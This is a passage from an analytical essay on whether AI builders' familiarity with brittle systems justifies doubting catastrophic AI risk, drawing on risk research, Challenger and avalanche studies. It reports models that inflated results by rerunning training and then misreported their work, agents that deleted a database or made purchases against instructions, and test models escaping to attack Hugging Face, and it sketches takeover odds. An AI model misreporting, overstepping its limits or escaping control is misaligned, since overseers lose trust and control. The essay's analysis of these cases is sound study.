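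A defender of lay intuition could reply that everybody has long experience of being outmatched, though not by machines. Children live with adults who know more than they do, and later they meet better chess players, cleverer salespeople, and government offices whose rules they can't follow. Kahneman and Klein accept that skilled intuition isn't restricted to professionals, since anyone can hear tension in a familiar voice. Much of the feedback on being outmatched is also quick and clear, as when someone loses an argument with a skilled lawyer. The exceptions are cases where the stronger side hides its success, as when a buyer never learns that he overpaid.

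This teaches people, roughly, that they will probably lose to someone much more capable whose aims conflict with theirs. That lesson should transfer to machines to some extent, because it concerns a difference in ability and a conflict of aims. A machine could exploit such a difference by familiar means such as persuasion, money or better planning. The closest precedent may be a large institution, which can pursue a target that hardly anyone inside it cares about.

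Other parts of the experience may not transfer. People judge others' intentions from their faces, their reputations and what they would want in the same position, and these cues could mislead them about a machine. More capable people are also less dangerous than their abilities alone would suggest, because they need other people's cooperation and have to obey laws, and many of them feel sympathy. Institutions depend on employees who can refuse orders or talk to the press. Someone who has done reasonably well among cleverer people may therefore be too relaxed about machines without these restraints, while someone whom powerful people have often hurt may be too frightened of machines that do not aim to harm anyone. The experience also provides no evidence about whether AI systems will have aims that conflict with ours, whereas people who test models have at least some.

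Engineers have had this kind of practice too, both as children and when losing arguments to lawyers. At most, a layperson may find it easier to imagine being outmatched by a machine because she doesn't spend her days correcting the mistakes of weak ones. That would be an advantage if future systems are very unlike current ones, but a disadvantage if they have similar weaknesses.

### Have experts judged other risks better?

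Experts and the public have disagreed about many hazards before AI. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine existing studies comparing their judgements and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately.

Both conclusions went against the accepted view. Most of the nine studies had reported large differences, usually with experts rating the risks lower. But Rowe and Wright found that the groups also differed socially and demographically, in ways that affect how people judge risk, and that this could have distorted the more recent results. Pew's sample of AI experts has a similar problem because it is mostly male.

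The evidence on accuracy was thin because only one of the nine studies had measured it. In 1985, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 hazards, from nuclear power to mountain climbing and spray cans, by the risk of death each posed across American society. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with actual yearly deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for three lay groups. However, there were only 15 experts, and Wright and colleagues doubt that they could have had special knowledge of so many different hazards. Experts and laypeople may also have understood "risk" differently. The experts seem to have treated it as the number of deaths, while laypeople may also have considered whether people choose the risk or can control it.

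A year after the review, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) reported a better test in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, which compared life insurance underwriters with university students. The task suited the underwriters, who assess the risk of death for a living. Both groups ranked causes of death fairly well but overestimated how likely they were, and the students did no worse than the underwriters when estimating probabilities directly. The underwriters were better at judging how many times more likely one cause of death was than another, though both groups underestimated these ratios.

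Both direct tests found that experts had some advantage over laypeople in judging risks, and with so little research, a larger advantage could easily have gone unnoticed. But both tests concerned causes of death with plentiful statistics, and expert judgement is more doubtful when the hazard is new. In the early 1990s, British politicians used selected expert predictions to reassure the public about eating beef from herds with mad cow disease, and the experts proved poor at predicting the deaths that followed.

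Wright and colleagues suspect that the underwriters' advantage was small because their job gives them little feedback. Trainees learn to agree with senior underwriters, and a bad decision may not be discovered until a customer dies 20 years into a 25-year policy. An AI researcher who estimates the chance of catastrophe learns at once whether colleagues find the number reasonable, but may wait decades for any evidence of whether it was right. If the colleagues have had no better feedback, their agreement is weak evidence that the number is accurate.

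## Does working with brittle systems justify skepticism?

Engineers get quick and clear feedback about how their systems fail, and many of them mention these failures when they explain why AI does not frighten them. Often what they have seen is a brittle system, which does well on familiar inputs and fails on slightly different ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of a program that can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". The argument for scepticism has three premises:

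1. People who build AI systems see them fail in ways that demonstrations hide.
2. These failures show that the systems lack general competence, the ability to cope with whatever comes up.
3. A system that lacks general competence cannot be catastrophically dangerous soon.

If all three are true, builders have good reason to doubt that catastrophe is near, and a layperson who has seen only the demonstrations should take those doubts seriously.

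### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of this argument in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said that worrying about evil superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had landed there. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he reasoned that AI was "still very limited". In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and saw no "realistic path" from his work to the dangers that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking described. Journalists also contrasted builders with outsiders. A Popular Science article quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* defined genuine researchers as "people who grapple with making systems that work at all".

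Ng was making a claim about timing. Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng granted robots might be intelligent some day. Yann LeCun seems to have held a similar view. A commenter under the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* summarises a video in which he said that human-level AI was not near, but that important issues would arise when it was.

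The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, explained why outsiders might overrate AI by distinguishing performance from competence in his 2017 essay on the "seven deadly sins" of predicting AI's future. When a person does one task well, we can usually guess what else they can do. Someone who translates a contract into French can presumably explain what a contract is. People apply the same rule to machines, but it fails because a program may be able to do the task and nothing related to it. Brooks had already argued in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) that this mistake distorts estimates of AI's danger as well as its benefits. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly called it a fallacy to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence.

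Brooks also thinks that people who don't understand a technology can't tell where its limits are. He imagines showing Isaac Newton a smartphone. Newton would have no idea how it worked, so he might expect it to run forever without recharging, or wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks says he meets the same problem in debates about the dangers of AI, when people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He doesn't consider this an argument, since nobody knows how to build the thing they are describing.

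This is a fair complaint about anyone who treats future AI as all-powerful, but uncertainty about a machine's limits doesn't justify assuming they are low. Brooks partly admits this. He thinks people probably underestimate AI's long-term effects, and he jokes that he should be wary of Arthur C. Clarke's law that distinguished elderly scientists are usually wrong when they call something impossible.

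### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who object to basing policy on extinction probabilities, offer the strongest current version of the sceptical case. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly. They expect the largest effects to take decades, because companies must turn new methods into products, and people and institutions must then learn to use them. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

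Their argument uses brittleness differently from Ng's. They expect AI's failures to keep people from giving it power too early, but they do not assume that it will stay weak. A system would have to perform reliably where less was at stake before anyone let it make important decisions, and a system without common sense would fail those earlier tests. On this view, when an engineer sees a system fail in testing, the safeguard is working.

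Narayanan and Kapoor have also warned against basing skepticism on a single disappointment. When interest in their essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone persuaded by one product might not have understood the essay's thesis.

Their position has since become more conditional. In earlier remarks quoted by O'Reilly, Narayanan said that even recursive self-improvement would probably not be an exception to the usual patterns. In July 2026, he defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He was not "losing sleep over it", but he said, "We're not AI skeptics." Four months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected capabilities to keep improving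 quickly. The best-known defenders of the sceptical view therefore now rely mainly on the slowness of institutions, rather than the weakness of AI, to argue that catastrophe is not near. Engineers may know no more about how slow institutions are than hospital managers do.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most direct reply. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to take over AI research within two to ten years, and it argues that cautious organisations don't determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a program that predicts blood poisoning, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it. After a chatbot on a major social network called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours, its owner took it down only briefly, and millions of people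 went on asking it questions. These cases are evidence that some people will adopt a system that has visibly failed, but they don't show that a government would give such a system control of anything on which millions of lives depend.

### Do demonstrations hide the failures?

A test by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, strongly supports the premise that people who look closely see failures others miss. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how the group asked models to invent a new training method. For comparison, it chose SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

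On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, so the researchers credited it with 15% after correcting for this. Fable 5's method did not help at all, yet both models wrote reports that implied success. Each had rerun nearly identical training many times, which would eventually make even a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Someone who read only the reports would have overrated both models. The researchers found the problem by checking the work.

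*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a similar test. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions from two unpublished papers. The researchers behind those papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The team spent over a hundred hours reading records of the agents' work. They found that the agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and had responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. The result is tentative because the agents wrote only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their well-known views could have influenced the work.

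Builders are no longer the only people who see AI fail. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people worldwide, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. A layperson who knew AI mainly from films and news reports in 2015 could have caught a chatbot inventing a legal case by 2026. Builders still know more about why and how often systems fail, but laypeople's worry can't come simply from never having seen a failure.

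### Distance lends enchantment

Sociologists of science have a theory that would explain why builders are less impressed than others. Harry Collins, who studied physicists' attempts to detect gravitational waves, observed that "distance lends enchantment". People further from the laboratory trust a result more because they don't see the faulty equipment and judgement calls behind it. Donald MacKenzie found a more complicated pattern when he studied nuclear missile guidance. The engineers knew the weaknesses of their systems. Officials who relied on the missiles but did not build them were the most certain of their accuracy, and outsiders who opposed the programme or favoured other weapons were the most doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty is lowest at a middle distance from the technology.

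O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey of AI researchers supports the idea that distance lends enchantment, because there is "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest". However, they mostly measured disagreement. Their respondents named many different worries and were divided over whether AGI is inevitable, but a group can disagree widely even if each member is certain. Testing the idea would require asking builders, committed users and outsiders how sure they are and comparing their answers.

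O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, which found that 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public. This is consistent with builders having mixed feelings, but it doesn't show that they were less sure than the public, because someone can be certain that a technology is both very useful and very dangerous.

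Even if the theory is right about AI, it gives only limited support to sceptics. It suggests that some people who predict either paradise or extinction trust the technology too much because they have never had to make it work. But it also implies that the people closest to AI should be uncertain, which is inconsistent with being sure that the risk is below 1%. In his comparison with Mars, Ng sounds far more confident than the theory would predict for a builder. The interviews with frontier lab researchers also complicate the theory, since most of these researchers saw a clearer path to automated AI research than academics did. They may be the people closest to AI, or they may be so committed to the technology that they belong in the trough.

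### Does failing at easy things show a lack of competence?

Brooks's distinction between performance and competence is a good reason not to infer too much from an AI's successes or failures. If a person can't follow simple instructions, we assume they can't do advanced mathematics, because human abilities tend to be correlated. Machine abilities are much less correlated, so an engineer who sees a model fail at something easy learns little about which hard things it can do.

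Results from autumn 2026 show how uneven these abilities are. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproved since 1859. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Meanwhile, Epoch AI was testing models on its own staff's ordinary work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including newer ones, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

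Some older claims about what AI could not do look dated beside these results. Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He concluded that AI was a long way from writing AI systems better than people do. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, follows AI's later progress on tasks, many of them in programming, using measurements by the research group METR. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time:

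| Year | Model | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| 2026 | Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

This is a more than thousandfold increase in about four years. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

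Brooks may have been right about the programs of 2017, but his inference that AI would keep their weaknesses for a long time failed, because seeing a weakness doesn't tell anyone how long it will last. Claims that AI wouldn't soon replace people have held up better. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), discussing Brooks's views, quotes a list of things that AI was "not on the verge" of doing, including replacing scientists. Epoch's test suggests that AI was still not on the verge of replacing AI researchers in October 2026. Newer models that probably knew the SDPO paper from their training also failed to match its result, so they had trouble carrying out an idea as well as having one. But these are selected examples, and scored forecasts are a fairer test of who expected what.

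Many AI researchers have doubted that current methods will lead to general competence. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. This figure, which sceptics often cite, is weaker evidence about danger than it seems. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" because she thinks AGI requires one more new idea, yet expect someone to have that idea within five years. Developers have also added new methods while scaling up old ones, so it isn't obvious what counts as a current approach. The question also did not cover whether AI could be dangerous without being general.

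### How much should brittleness lower the estimate?

Suppose today's systems are brittle and an engineer knows this better than anyone. How much less worried this should make her depends on whether she would expect the same brittleness if AI were going to become catastrophically dangerous. Early aircraft, for example, crashed constantly, and they would have done so whether or not later aircraft would destroy cities.

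Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let *H* be the hypothesis that AI will cause a catastrophe and *B* the observation that today's systems are brittle. Then

P(*H* given *B*) = P(*H*) × P(*B* if *H*) ÷ [P(*H*) × P(*B* if *H*) + P(not *H*) × P(*B* if not *H*)].

Say the engineer starts with a risk of 10%. She thinks systems had a 95% chance of being this brittle by now if no catastrophe is coming, and a 90% chance if one is. The rule gives 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the catastrophe and 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 for its absence. Her new estimate is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.855), or about 9.5%, so the brittleness has hardly changed it. The table shows her new estimate if she thinks a coming catastrophe would have made brittleness less likely.

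| Chance of today's brittleness if a catastrophe is coming | Chance if none is coming | Risk after seeing the brittleness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 5.5% |
| 0.086 | 0.95 | 1.0% |

To get from 10% to 1% on this evidence alone, she has to believe that a world heading for catastrophe would have had less than a 9% chance of containing systems as brittle as today's. That is easier to defend for a catastrophe in 2027 than for one in 2060, which would leave plenty of time to fix the faults. Brittleness is therefore much better evidence against danger soon than against danger at all, so it supports Ng's original claim better than it supports dismissing the risk altogether.

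An engineer who has seen hundreds of failures may feel that she has far more evidence than this, but the failures aren't independent. Once she knows that current systems are brittle, she expects the next one to fail, so seeing it fail adds very little evidence. If each of 100 failures were independent evidence with likelihoods of 0.90 and 0.95, her estimate would fall from 10% to about 0.05%. Treating failures as independent may be one way that long experience makes people more confident than their evidence allows. Impressive demonstrations are similarly weak evidence of danger, because we would see plenty of them even if AI remained a useful tool.

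A trend over time is more informative than any number of failures at one moment. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and introduced faults such as broken tools. One of their measures, consistency, tracks how predictable a model is, separately from how capable it is. A model that succeeds at a task with frequency *p* scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task. It scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

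Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. They remained inconsistent, and rewording an instruction could still make many of them fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This is better evidence for sceptics than the usual collection of silly mistakes, because if reliability came automatically with capability, we would expect a larger improvement. But the newest models broke rules such as checking a customer's identity much less often, and they estimated their own chances of success more accurately. The tests also covered only two sets of tasks, one of which had 26 tasks after the researchers removed faulty ones.

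The engineer should also ask whether the remaining weakness would slow everything else down. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain why it might. If AI makes half of the work of research a hundred times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job still takes just over half as long as before. That time can't fall much further until someone finds a way to automate the slow half too. Owen and Bye think AI is still far from automating AI research, but they call progress "exceptionally fast" and say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

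### Can a brittle system be catastrophically dangerous?

Unreliability makes some kinds of catastrophe less likely. A system trying to take power from humanity would probably have to do many things in a row without people noticing. If it had to complete 100 steps, had a 99% chance of succeeding at each, and could not recover from a mistake, its chance of completing them all would be about 37%. Failed attempts would also warn people, who could then shut the system down or strengthen their defences.

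For other kinds of harm, a low success rate is enough. A program that breaks into a computer network on one try in ten will almost certainly get in at least once in 50 independent tries, as long as nobody stops it. An attacker using AI can discard its failures and keep what works. The system doesn't need general competence either, since it could be very bad at planning a holiday and still be good at finding weaknesses in software.

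Brooks makes a separate argument about highly competent systems. He finds it absurd that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal yet not understand the trouble it was causing. If incompetent systems are also harmless, this would leave almost nothing to fear, because any system able to do great damage would understand the harm and avoid it. But a system could understand that an action is harmful and still take it, just as a con artist understands what his victims want and cheats them anyway.

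In a small example from the Epoch test, Owen and Bye report from the test's records that both models recognised that their reruns would falsely inflate the results, and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of a model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Still, an engineer who read those records would learn that the models were worse at research than they claimed and that they would misreport their own work. The same experience gives her reason to expect danger to arrive later, but also to worry about it more.

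Incompetent systems can also do harm when people give them power. Rabanser and colleagues list three incidents: an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, an OpenAI agent bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. In each case, the failure did harm because nobody checked the action before it took effect. The researchers argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is unacceptable if it acts alone.

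These incidents were far from catastrophic, and brittle AI has so far caused mostly repairable damage. To kill millions, a brittle system would need control of something like weapons or a power grid, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect testing to keep it from getting that control. Testing should work best against systems that fail often and visibly. It is less effective against a system that passes every test and then fails under untested conditions, and less effective still where competition leads people to skip the tests. An engineer who knows how an agent fails is well placed to warn against letting it run a power grid, but someone else usually decides whether to connect it.

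## Does familiarity make researchers complacent?

An engineer will warn others about a failure only if she takes it seriously herself, and people often stop worrying about a danger after living with it for years without coming to harm. If this has happened to AI researchers, their calm comes from uneventful work and is weak evidence about the risk. Psychologists have tested how uneventful experience affects people's choices, and accidents in other fields show the harm that can follow.

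### Why experience hides rare events

In decisions from experience, people base their choices on outcomes they have sampled, not on stated probabilities. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered 100 students in Israel choices between two options for small sums of real money. Half read the odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to sample outcomes before choosing one to play for real.

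In one problem, the students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned them by sampling.

The samplers mostly saw too few outcomes to judge how common the rare event was. Across the six problems in the study, they typically stopped after about 15 presses, or around seven per button, and 78% of the time they saw the rare event less often than expected from its true probability. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent outcomes also influenced choices more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. A rare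 event has usually not happened recently, so it may have little influence even on someone with long experience.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is a mistake. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) describe Fox and Hadar's objection that the students simply drew too few samples, but argue that people give rare events too little weight even after allowing for this. If small samples are the whole problem, engineers at AI companies can solve it by pooling their records, but better records will not be enough if people also discount the rare failures they have seen.

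The students who read the odds also erred, choosing as if rare events were more likely than they were. They picked the option with the higher average payoff 51% of the time, compared with 41% for the samplers. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this difference between reading and sampling could lead doctors and parents to disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about 1 in 14,000 children has a seizure after a certain vaccination. The doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children and may never have seen a seizure. An engineer is in the doctor's position, and a layperson who reads about AI disasters is in the parent's. The doctor is right to recommend the vaccine, so even if experience makes engineers calmer, that would not show that they are too calm.

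### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a process fails once in 1,000 trials and an engineer runs it 500 times. The chance that she sees no failures is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If 100 engineers did the same, about 61 would see no failures, 30 would see one, and 9 would see more than one. Most of them could honestly report that the process had never failed in their trials. Yet together they would have seen about 50 failures in 50,000 trials, which is the true rate.

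If the process fails with probability *p*, the chance of 500 clean trials is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, so an engineer with 500 clean trials can rule out only failure rates above 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is six times the process's real failure rate. For long records, dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same limit.

| Clean trials in a row | Highest failure rate that the record leaves open |
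|---|---|
| 24 | 12% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

The calculation also assumes that the next trial will be like the earlier ones. An engineer may have run a chatbot 500 times without it breaking out of its test environment, but those runs alone don't show whether it was able to. If it lacked the skill, she has learned almost nothing about whether a more skilled model would break out. When a later model acquires the skill, she has to start counting again from close to zero. Some of what she knows may still apply, because developers often build successive models in similar ways, but she can't work out how much from the number of clean trials.

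The most serious problem with relying on long experience in AI is that the extra years a veteran has over a newcomer were mostly spent with weak systems.

### Trained skiers on familiar slopes

Avalanche accidents give some evidence that familiarity can weaken the judgement of people who know a danger well. *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (McCammon, 2004) reviewed 715 accidents in the United States between 1972 and 2003. McCammon took up the subject after a friend, an experienced skier with avalanche training, died on a popular route the friend had visited less than a week before.

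McCammon scored each accident by how many of seven warning signs had been present, such as recent heavy snowfall or an official hazard warning. Almost three quarters of the accidents had at least three. Scores were higher on familiar ground than on unfamiliar ground, and the difference was greatest for the groups with the most training. On familiar slopes, these groups exposed themselves to about as much hazard as groups with little or no training.

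An earlier study, McCammon's *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States*, found a similar limit to training's benefits. In 344 accidents, trained victims had taken fewer risks overall, but only because they took better precautions while exposing themselves to no less hazard. An AI engineer could likewise become very good at containing failures while still working with equally dangerous systems.

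In *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education*, Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues (2020) caution against reading too much into accident records, which leave out everyone who came home safely. If trained skiers spend more days in the mountains, they will have more accidents even if they judge each slope better. The records could also mislead if familiar slopes really are safer, perhaps because skiers have packed down the snow. Accidents there would then tend to happen when more warning signs were present, so they would have higher scores even if nobody had become careless. McCammon accepts that local knowledge may explain part of the difference, and that his data can show only correlations.

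Johnson and colleagues agree with him that the mountains are a bad place to learn from experience. A skier who makes a poor decision usually comes to no harm and may conclude that the decision was a good one.

### Challenger, and what the engineers knew

NASA had launched the space shuttle 24 times without losing one before Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Hot gas had also eroded O-rings on several earlier flights.

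The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, argues that NASA's staff gradually came to accept the erosion, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. Everyone at the agency knew about the problem, but the warning signs were hard to read. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the fault. At other times the damage was unusually bad, but in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that staff took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. The same thing happened with insulating foam that kept breaking off the fuel tank, and in 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another seven people.

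Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated Challenger, criticises officials in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* for treating each successful flight as evidence that the next would be safe. On one flight, a seal eroded to a third of the depth it could withstand in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode, so any erosion showed that something was wrong.

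He also found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The shuttle's flight record could not have supported that figure, since 24 flights without a loss can't rule out a risk of 1 in 9.

The risk probably was about that high. A later NASA study, reported by collectSPACE, put it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. If those figures are right, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was only about 7%. Hamlin (2011) adds in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the shuttle became hardly any safer over those 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of danger. Large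 improvements came only after the accidents had revealed those dangers.

The comparison between engineers and managers favours people with hands-on experience. The engineers underestimated the risk by a factor of about 10, while the managers underestimated it by a factor of about 10,000. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, also advised against launching Challenger in the cold. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them.

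However, some engineers did not see the danger clearly. Times Higher Education quotes Vaughan's finding that the managers and engineers who worked most closely on the boosters had come to regard the joints as an acceptable risk. Engineers also disagreed about the shuttle's main engines. Those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, those at a NASA centre at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA at 1 or 2 in 100. The people who built the engines were therefore the least worried of the three, although NASA's managers were even less worried.

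Hands-on knowledge seems to have given the engineers a much better idea of how often the shuttle might fail, without keeping them from getting used to a particular fault. The case supports listening to an AI company's engineers over its executives when the engineers are more worried. It does not show that engineers judge better than laypeople, because nobody asked laypeople for an estimate.

### When the calm was justified

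These cases are well known because they ended in disaster. People also grow calmer about dangers that really are small, as they did with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

Scientists raised the first alarm. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) describes how Pollack learned in 1971 that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that this might cause cancer in people. In 1974, Berg and other American scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and researchers around the world observed it. In February 1975, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California decided that the work could go on under strict guidelines.

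In the late 1970s, Time's *Not so dangerous after all?* reported that most experts thought they had greatly overstated the dangers of recombinant DNA, while many laypeople were still frightened. Two decades after the Asilomar conference, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without incident. They concluded that the scientists who had relied on "their intuition and expertise" in 1975 to argue that there was no risk had been right. Berg and Singer had both helped to organise the conference, so they were admitting that their own fears had been exaggerated.

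Experience led to the right conclusion here partly because there were so many trials. A few hundred safe experiments could not have ruled out a risk of around 1% each, but three million would rule out anything above one in a million. Scientists also learned why the experiments were safer than they had feared. Some had worried that moving genes between species would breach a natural barrier, but then found that such exchanges happen in nature.

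Precautions may have prevented some accidents in the early years, which would make that part of the record less reassuring. But regulators relaxed the rules as knowledge grew, and by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated and some were part of high school courses. Many of the experiments in the record had also been inconceivable in 1975. So experience with early versions of a technology can sometimes be a good guide to later ones.

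AI researchers could have similarly good reasons for being calm if they understood why their systems behave well and had tested that understanding on systems able to do serious harm. A long record without disaster would not be enough. The feared danger also grows differently with AI than with recombinant DNA. People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe expect little harm while systems are weak and much more once they are very capable, so both sides would expect a safe record with weak systems.

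### The incidents of 2026

AI developers no longer have a record free of incidents. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its agents had acted outside their limits, some of which affected other organisations. Researchers can treat such incidents as near misses that reveal a danger before it does great harm, or they can grow so used to them that the next one doesn't alarm them.

OpenAI's response to the most serious case looks like an attempt to learn from a near miss. In July, models it was testing escaped and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced this the next day, according to SiliconANGLE. The company and two outside research firms published technical accounts in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In September, OpenAI introduced a new process for staff to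 report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By the end of that month, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, it had also paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July, whereas NASA kept flying despite the O-ring erosion before it lost Challenger.

OpenAI treated another case, the wiki incident, more like a routine event. Its agents had written to several websites, and Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks and kept quiet. SiliconANGLE explains that OpenAI saw the activity as another instance of a kind of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) that it had already documented. Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA, where people worried less about faults they had seen before. After the report, OpenAI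 acknowledged that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents, because they had begun to affect the outside world in new ways.

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under the new framework. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four others reported a month later. OpenAI rated two of these critical, but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. Slow discovery isn't the same as complacency, though, since staff can't get used to something they haven't noticed.

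The number of incidents could make staff more complacent or less. Parekh quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. With so many examples, engineers are unlikely to underestimate how often models misbehave in minor ways. But nobody can study that many closely, so staff have to sort them into known types, which makes it easier to dismiss the next one as more of the same.

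Engineers can no longer think that models never misbehave, but they may also become complacent because models misbehave all the time and nothing terrible happens. This would repeat the mistake of the officials who saw a safety factor in partly eroded seals. If an agent breaks its limits, those limits have failed, even if it does little damage.

Disclosures and new procedures don't prove that developers are learning, because NASA also reviewed its faults carefully before every flight. It would be more convincing if similar incidents became rarer as models became more capable.

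### Is there direct evidence about AI staff?

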